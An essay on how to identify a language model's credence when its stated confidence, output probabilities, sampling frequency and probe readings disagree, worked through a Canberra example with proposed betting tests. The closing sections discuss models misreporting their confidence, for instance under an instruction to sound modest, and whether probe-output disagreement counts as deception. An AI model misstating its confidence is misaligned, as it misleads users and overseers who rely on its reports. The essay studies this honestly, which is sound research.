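A researcher could offer the model one point for a right answer about Canberra, nothing for passing, and a penalty of 3, 5 or 10 points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model's credence in its answer is above 0.75, 0.83 or 0.91, respectively.

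| Credence in Canberra | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.78 | Answer | Pass | Pass |
| 0.85 | Answer | Answer | Pass |
| 0.95 | Answer | Answer | Answer |

A model might answer every time regardless of its credence, so a researcher should also offer it a bet that gains ten points if Canberra is not the capital of Australia and loses one if it is. A model with a credence of 0.95 that Canberra is the capital should refuse this bet, while a model that accepts every bet will take it.

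### The best calibrated signal

We could instead choose the signal that best matches the facts, since beliefs are supposed to be true and Lewis's principle of charity favours interpretations on which a model's confidence is reasonable. But if a model's credence is by definition its best calibrated signal, a model with one well-calibrated signal can never be overconfident, even if it bets badly.

The best signal also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 versions of open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, output probabilities were the best calibrated signal and stated percentages the worst. But when some of the models wrote free answers, token probabilities had a larger calibration error than verbal hedges (0.54 against 0.49). *When LLMs Agree, Are They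 Right?* (2026) reports that on 50 hard science questions, GPT-4.1-mini's sampling frequency correlated best with being right, but its stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep. The differences were within the margin of error.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and measured its token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.73. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching between the two contexts changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

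To apply the rule to the Canberra example, a researcher would need the model's answers to many other questions. Suppose 82% of the answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right, and 85% of those with a probe reading of 0.85 are right. Under the rule, the probe's 0.85 is then the signal that counts. But the researcher fitted the probe to an answer key, which gives it an unfair advantage, and an outside observer's forecast of the model's accuracy could outperform the stated confidence in the same way.

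### The signal least affected by post-training

Post-training teaches a model how to talk to people, which may include sounding sure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above output probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The model's internal states may hold better information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the activations that closely tracks the share of right answers (a correlation of 0.80), even when nobody has asked about confidence. These results seem to favor trusting internal signals over anything the model writes.

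However, post-training changes the internal signals too. Terranova and colleagues found that it generally worsened the calibration of output probabilities and sampling frequencies, and improved the calibration of stated confidence. People also learn from others how confident to be, and we don't try to remove that influence to find out what they believe. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that training for truth can create beliefs, removing the effects of that training could remove the beliefs too.

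In the Canberra case, this rule favours the probe's 0.85 or the output probability of the pretrained version. If a researcher asked the pretrained version the same question and it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.95, she would have reason to suspect that post-training had lowered the assistant's probability to 0.72, but the 0.95 would still come from a different model.

### One quantity behind all four

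Perhaps the signals are all imperfect measurements of the same thing, like readings from several inaccurate thermometers in one room. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a version of this idea. It examines whether the difference between two answers' logits reflects a hidden variable that tracks the evidence for one answer over the other. Confidence is then the probability that the chosen answer is right, given the value of that variable.

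Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred number could predict most of a capable model's answers and decisions, but they didn't test whether it could also predict output probabilities or probe readings. Kumaran and colleagues studied the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Once they had its activations from just before an answer, knowing either its output probability or its stated confidence barely improved their predictions of the other. This suggests that the two signals have a common source. But that source is a long list of numbers, and Kumaran and colleagues think it has at least two components, one tied to producing the answer and the other to evaluating it.

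The low correlations are also a problem. If two signals measure one quantity with independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that quantity. So if two equally good signals had a correlation of 0.35, each would have a correlation of √0.35, or about 0.59, with the quantity, which would explain only 35% of the variation in each signal.

On this view, none of the Canberra figures is the credence itself, and we can't simply average them, because some signals may be biased. The researcher would have to estimate each signal's bias and noise from other questions. For example, if the model's stated confidence was usually 15 points above the hidden quantity, a stated confidence of 95% would be evidence of a credence of 80%.

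### Different propositions or different believers

Sometimes the signals disagree only because they concern different propositions. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to choose where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. It chose "school" with an output probability of 0.99 but expressed a certainty of only 0.20, which they classify as internal overconfidence. Both numbers may be reasonable, though, because "school" is clearly the expected answer and nobody could know where an unspecified person met a friend.

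The Canberra figures might differ for a similar reason. The sampling frequency measures how often the model will say "Canberra", and a person could be 95% sure of the capital but say the wrong city more than 5% of the time when tired. This explanation can't remove every conflict, though. Once a model has answered "Canberra", confidence that its answer is right amounts to confidence that Canberra is the capital, so the stated 95% and the output probability of 0.72 seem to concern the same proposition.

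They could still belong to different believers. If credences belong to instances, the 100 runs involve 100 believers, and the 22 that didn't name Canberra may have different credences from the rest. A researcher could ask each run how confident it is in its own answer and in Canberra. If the runs that answered "Sydney" also stated 95% for Sydney, that figure might reflect commitment to whatever answer was already in the text. This is a serious possibility, because when Kim and Kang supplied the answers, models stated only about 6 percentage points more confidence in a right answer than in another model's plausible wrong answer.

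### No determinate credence

The signals may disagree because there is nothing definite for them to measure. Ghosh and colleagues measured stated confidence in three ways: a percentage, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these measures were only −0.07 to 0.25. The model stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but it passed in 27% of those, even though answering was worthwhile for anyone more than two-thirds sure.

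These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Smolin and Wilder's results for stronger models are much more orderly. A bad questionnaire can also produce inconsistent answers from someone with definite opinions. For Canberra, we should conclude that the model has no determinate credence only if its choices still fail to settle on a value after we remove the other causes of disagreement. If the model consistently refuses both sides of bets over some range of odds, an imprecise credence would explain its choices better.

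### An order of tests

These rules are less opposed than they look, because several of them describe problems to rule out before applying another. A researcher could proceed in this order:

1. Check that the signals concern the same proposition. "Canberra is the capital" and "the model will say Canberra" need separate numbers.
2. Take the measurements in the same context and from the same believer, for example in copies of one conversation just after the model has answered "Canberra".
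3. Group different wordings of an answer, set aside questions with several right answers, and estimate from other questions how far training has pushed the output probabilities towards 0 or 1.
4. Find out which signal best predicts bets on both sides of many propositions, then alter the internal state behind it and see whether the bets change by the right amount.

The third step brings some of the Canberra figures closer together. Counting only "Yes" and "No" raises the output probability from 0.72 to 0.80 if "No" has a probability of 0.18. The probe's 0.85 can also be adjusted for the share of correct answers in its training data. If that share was 70%, the same activations would have given 0.71 had it been 50%. The sampling frequency of 0.78 is close to 0.80, but it is an independent estimate of the model's credence only if the model names each city in proportion to its credence in that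 answer.

The researcher can use the bets to choose between the two remaining figures, the stated 95% and the one of around 0.8. If the model answers at a penalty of 3 but passes at 5 and 10, its credence is between 0.75 and 0.83, and its stated confidence is exaggerated. If it answers at all three penalties and refuses the bet against Canberra, its credence is above 0.91, and the stated 95% is the best guide to it. Both conclusions assume that points affect the model's choices and that it weighs gains and losses equally, which the researcher would have to check with other bets.

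We can treat choices as decisive without accepting that credences are only dispositions to bet. A mentalist needs the intervention in the fourth step to show that an internal state produces the choices. Someone who agrees with Lennertz that credences are thoughts about probability can also use the test, since a model that believes the probability is 95% should usually act on it. Eriksson and Hájek could object that a model without preferences might still have a credence, and for such a model the test would be inconclusive.

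### Misreport and poor self-knowledge

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and states 60% confidence, while a probe reads 0.95. The model may still be honest. If its bets also fit a credence of 0.60, it is underconfident but reports its confidence accurately, and the probe has only detected that answers like this one are usually right.

If the model's bets fit 0.95, its stated 60% is wrong about its credence. The statement is a misreport if the model can report the higher figure but something else, such as an instruction to sound modest, leads it to write a lower one. To test this, the researcher could remove the instruction. If the model then states 95% while its bets and the probe reading stay the same, the information was already available for the report when the model stated 60%.

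The disagreement reflects poor self-knowledge if the state that guides the model's bets has no effect on its report. Raising or lowering that state would then change the bets but not the stated 60%, even under prompts that reward accurate reports. Similarly, a person may say she is unsure of an answer and then be surprised by how much she is willing to stake on it.

Training can make it hard to tell whether a model is unable to report its internal signal or has learned to report something else. A model might write "60%" because post-training rewarded modest answers, rather than because of an instruction that a researcher could remove. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training a model to state calibrated confidence seemed to improve how it translated an existing internal signal into words. The model may previously have been unable to report that signal, or the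 training may have overcome a habit of reporting something else.

A probe that contradicts a model's answer therefore isn't enough to show deception. Liu and colleagues label a case "deception" (their quotation marks) when the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong, but they add that such a case doesn't show that the model believes one thing and chooses to say another. When Goel and colleagues' models didn't mention the planted errors, they were also more likely failing to use information than misreporting it, since the arithmetic problems gave them no reason to hide a mistake.
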